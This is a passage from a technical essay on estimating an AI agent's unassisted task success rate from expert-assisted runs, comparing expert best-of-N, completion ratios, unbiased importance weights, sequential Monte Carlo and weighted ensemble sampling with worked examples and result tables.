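Phuong and colleagues measure the help in bits of information. In information theory, pointing out an item that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They assume that the draft in position i has a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) of being the one the expert wants. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to one over an endless list. Choosing draft i therefore costs

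log₂(i(i + 1)) bits,

which is 1 bit for the first draft, 2.6 for the second and 8.1 for the sixteenth. Adding up the bits over a run and converting the total back to a probability gives the estimate of V, the unassisted success rate:

V ≈ ∏ 1/(i(i + 1)), with one factor for each message.

If the expert takes the first draft, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

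A run in which the expert only chose among the agent's proposals has a weight above zero, unlike a run with a hint, because the agent wrote every message and could have produced the whole run alone. Support still fails where the expert always rejects drafts from which the agent would have succeeded, because those successes never appear in the data.

### Why easy steps ruin the estimate

Let s be the share of the agent's drafts that the expert would accept at a given step. If the expert picks at random among the acceptable drafts in a long list, each acceptable action becomes 1/s times as likely as when the agent works alone, so its importance weight is s. When nearly every draft makes progress, the weight should be close to one, but the best-of-N formula never gives more than 1/2. Multiplying these weights over a run of 30 messages gives an estimate of at most one in a billion, however easy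 the messages were.

The effect is clear in one of the ten tasks from Højmark and colleagues' milestone experiment, in which the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and continue for eight submissions. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of its unassisted runs, but the expert method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, which is what eight steps at one bit each give (2⁻⁸).

They also argue that no formula can convert the number of bits into a success rate. Suppose an easy task needs few bits and a hard task needs many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total by at least one bit but barely changes its success rate. With enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different success rates.

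This argument rules out any formula based on the total alone. Leaving the first draft out of the count, so that trivial steps add nothing, does not fix the method, because the expert also takes the first draft when it is the only acceptable one of 16. The correct weight is about 1 for a trivial step and about 1/16 in the other case, so the evaluator needs to know how many drafts were acceptable.

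### Results on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N with 16 drafts per message and three runs per task, graded on the final answer. They also tried an alternative, the expert completion ratio. At each step, the expert records the share of drafts that make progress, then picks the best draft and continues. The estimate is based on the product of these shares.

| Task | Full runs, all milestones required | Full runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N | Expert completion ratio |
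|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
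| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Expert best-of-N's estimates were too low on every task and almost useless for ranking the tasks. Its estimate for the agent-script task, which the agent rarely solved, was higher than its estimate for the freon problem, which the agent solved 91% of the time. The rank correlation between its estimates and the final-answer rates was about 0.07.

The completion ratio did much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. For the debugging task it gave 29.8%, almost exactly the 30% success rate of runs that had to pass every milestone. For the freon problem it gave 23.9%, but the actual rate was 58% when runs had to pass every milestone and 91% when only the final answer counted. On average it missed the final-answer rates by 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for best-of-N. An evaluator still could not rely on it, because it can be wrong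 by 67 points, as it was for the freon problem.

### A weight that gives a lower bound

A small change to the completion ratio makes it clear what the resulting estimate measures. The agent writes N independent drafts after history h, and the expert marks each one as acceptable or not. The software then picks one of the m acceptable drafts at random. If no draft is acceptable, the run ends and counts as zero.

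Consider a run where the expert chooses only once and the agent then finishes alone, with outcome Y. The estimate from this run is (m/N) × Y. Let f(a) be the agent's chance of success after action a. Each acceptable draft has a 1/m chance of being picked, so for a given set of drafts the average estimate is

(m/N) × Σ (1/m) × f(a) = (1/N) × Σ f(a), summed over the acceptable drafts.

The number of acceptable drafts cancels. Each draft is a fair sample of what the agent would do, so the average over many sets of drafts is the probability that the agent alone takes an acceptable action and then succeeds. *Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2015) proves a general version in which the samples can have unequal weights. Its method picks one sample with probability proportional to its weight and pairs it with the average weight.

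In a longer run, the expert marks drafts at every message and the evaluator multiplies the shares:

estimate = Y × ∏ (mₜ/N).

The argument works backward from the last message, where the one-step result applies directly. At the message before it, the rest of the calculation gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding by acceptable steps from there. This estimate can replace f(a), and the same cancellation follows. The same reasoning applies at each earlier message, so the average over all runs is the probability that the agent alone succeeds using only acceptable steps. V also includes successes that involve other steps, so it is at least as large as this probability. A single estimate can still exceed V by chance.

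The expert's mistakes cannot raise the average above V, even if the expert is inconsistent or judges each draft against the others. Accepting a useless draft leads to runs that fail and count as zero, and rejecting a useful one lowers the average. The evaluator doesn't need the agent's token probabilities or a model of when the expert intervenes.

However, the lower bound can be far too low if the expert rejects mistakes that the agent would have corrected. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of mistyping a command at each of ten steps, but always notices and fixes the mistake. V is 100%, but an expert who rejects every mistyped draft would give an average estimate of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This may partly explain why the completion ratio was so low for the freon problem. The expert should therefore reject only drafts that make success nearly impossible, which may be hard to judge.

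Scores can remove this bias. The expert gives every draft a score above zero, the software picks a draft in proportion to its score, and the factor for that step becomes

average score of all the drafts / score of the chosen draft.

If four of ten drafts score 1 and six score 0.1, the average score is 0.46. The software picks one of the four better drafts 87% of the time and multiplies the run's weight by 0.46. The other 13% of the time, it picks one of the remaining six and multiplies the weight by 4.6. The average of the final estimates is exactly V because every draft can be picked. The disadvantage is that several factors of 4.6 in one run multiply to a very large weight.

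### Three ways to spoil it

The estimate can be biased if the expert doesn't pick at random among the acceptable drafts. Suppose half of the agent's drafts are acceptable. Half of the acceptable drafts are good and always lead to success, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. Rejected drafts never succeed. V is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 30%. An expert who picks the best of 16 drafts will nearly always find a good one, so the estimate is about 0.5 × 1 = 50%. The completion ratio has this problem because its expert picks the best draft at every message. Taking the most probable acceptable draft can also bias the estimate, because that draft may lead to better or worse results than a typical one.

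The average has to include failed runs, each counted as a probability of zero. Højmark and colleagues excluded them in the expert best-of-N test because a probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. If half of the drafts at a single step are acceptable and 40% of the acceptable ones lead to success, the correct estimate is 20%, but excluding the failures raises it to 50%. Best-of-N estimates were too low in their test even with this upward bias. The evaluator should also average the probabilities rather than the bits. Estimates of 10% and 0.1% average about 5%, but averaging their bits and converting back gives 1%.

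Removing duplicates also changes the share of drafts that are acceptable. If eight of ten drafts are the same correct command and the other two are different wrong commands, 80% are acceptable. After the software removes duplicates, one of the three remaining drafts is acceptable.

### Reading fewer drafts

Marking 16 drafts at every message takes a lot of expert time, and at easy steps most of it is wasted. Reading the drafts in random order and executing the first acceptable one would be quicker. However, one divided by the number of drafts read, the obvious weight for this method, is too high on average.

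Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) solve the same problem in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their software draws tokens from a language model until one satisfies a rule, such as the syntax of a database query. It uses that token but keeps drawing until it finds a second valid one, which lets it calculate an unbiased weight. If the second valid token is draw number T, the weight is 1/(T − 1).

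An expert could do the same with an agent's drafts. If the third and seventh drafts are the first two acceptable ones, the agent executes the third and the step gets a factor of 1/6. The table compares the average factors when the drafts come in random order and the expert can ask for as many as needed.

| Share of acceptable drafts | Best-of-N factor, 1/(i(i + 1)) | One over the number read, 1/i | Reading on to a second, 1/(T − 1) |
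|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 26% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 4.7% | 1% |

In this setting, the best-of-N factor is nearly right for hard steps but off by half for trivial ones. Most runs contain many more easy steps than hard ones, so the errors add up to a severe underestimate of the agent's unassisted success rate. Sorting the drafts by probability, as in the original method, would change these averages.

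If the expert reads until they find a second acceptable draft, a trivial step takes only two drafts, but a step where one draft in ten is acceptable takes 20 on average, and a step where one in a hundred is acceptable takes 200. The evaluator could limit the number of drafts in advance and count the run as zero if the expert reaches the limit. This would lower the estimate on average, so it would still be a lower bound.

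### Three steps, worked through

Suppose a task has three steps, at which 50%, 10% and 40% of the agent's drafts are acceptable. Three acceptable steps always lead to success, and nothing else does, so V is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%. The agent writes ten drafts at each step, and the evaluator does three runs:

| Run | Acceptable at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
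| A | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Success | 2.0% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | Stopped | 0% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Success | 2.4% |

The average is 1.5%. Excluding run B would raise it to 2.2%. If the first acceptable drafts in run A had been in positions 1, 6 and 2, the best-of-N formula would have given 1/2 × 1/42 × 1/6, or 0.2%.

With 100 such runs, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 100 unassisted runs. Matching that precision without an expert would take about 3,500 runs. But the expert has to read about 2,650 drafts, so the method makes most sense when running the agent takes a lot of time or money compared with reading its drafts.

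### Sequential Monte Carlo

Run B was wasted after its second step. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces such waste by carrying out many runs side by side and redistributing them as they go. After each step, the software fills every place with a copy of one of the current runs, chosen in proportion to its latest weight. Runs with high weights may get several copies, and runs with low weights tend to disappear. The evaluator then multiplies the average weight at each step:

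estimate = (average weight at step 1) × (average weight at step 2) × …

In the example, the average share at the first step is 50%. Suppose the redistribution happens to keep one copy of each run. The average at the second step is 10%. Run B has a weight of zero, and C has twice the weight of A, so the software fills the three places with one copy of A and two of C. At the third step, each of these runs draws 10 new drafts, and 4, 3 and 5 of them are acceptable, an average of 40%. All three runs succeed, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%.

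Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) apply this technique to text in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiply each text's probability under the model by a score for the finished text, and estimate the sum over all possible texts. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that sum is V. Their method steers the sampling with "twist functions", which predict how well a partial text will turn out. The best twist function here would be a perfect value model. A poor one makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as it never rules out a text that would have succeeded. An expert's scores could serve as a twist function, but yes-or-no marks can rule out successful runs, so they give only a lower bound on V.

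*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) proves that the product of averages is unbiased for any number of parallel runs. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues use the technique to combine several models, and they divide by the total weight when they measure accuracy. Dividing by the total weight would not estimate V. In the three-step example, it would give 100% instead of 2%, because every run that takes three acceptable steps succeeds.

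The milestone method, when it starts from the agent's own successes, is a special case in which a run gets a weight of 1 if it passes the milestone and 0 if it does not. Using shares of drafts as weights gives the evaluator more information per run, because with weights of only 0 or 1, a run in which the agent happens to choose well gets the same weight whether the share was 1 in 10 or 9 in 10.

Redistribution helps only a little in the three-step example, where it reduces the standard error for 100 runs from about 0.24 to 0.21 points. It should help more when some runs have reached much better positions than others. Like restarts, it requires copying the environment along with the agent's context.

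Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Monte Carlo* that the technique works with tool-using agents whose token probabilities are not available. They train a small value model on the agent's own runs and use it to decide which partial runs to copy. In online shopping, simulated science and a crafting game, their agents scored well above agents that relied on prompting alone. Hwang and colleagues wanted to improve the agents, so they keep the best run at the end, and its score measures the agent and the value model together. An evaluator who wanted V would have to keep all the runs and correct for the redistribution.

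### Letting the expert direct the effort

An expert can also help estimate the success rate without choosing any actions. Højmark and colleagues suggested trying weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physical simulation. The evaluator pauses a set of unassisted runs, sorts them into groups, and continues more runs from the groups that look promising. Each group keeps its total weight, however many runs it contains.

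For example, an evaluator pauses 100 runs halfway, and the expert judges 90 stuck and 10 promising. For each group, the software continues 50 copies of runs chosen at random from that group. Each stuck copy counts for 0.90/50 = 1.8% and each promising copy for 0.10/50 = 0.2%. If one stuck copy and 25 promising ones succeed, the estimate is 1.8% + 25 × 0.2% = 6.8%. This is an unbiased estimate of V itself, because the agent makes every choice and the expert only decides where to spend the remaining time. An expert who sorts the runs badly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

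Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove this for language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and test it on single responses. They group partial texts automatically, at first by the model's internal activity and later by a score for the harmful behaviour they are looking for. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples, the best grouping gave estimates with slightly less than half the variance of ordinary sampling.

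That is a modest gain, and poor groupings increased the variance. Grouping by the toxicity score alone gave 2.6 times the variance of ordinary sampling, probably because the score is not very informative early in a story. Random groups gave more than five times the variance, and 91% of those estimates were zero. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of an estimate was larger than the rate itself. An expert who can tell early which of an agent's runs are promising might do better, but when language models forecast agents' success partway through a run, their accuracy was often close to chance.
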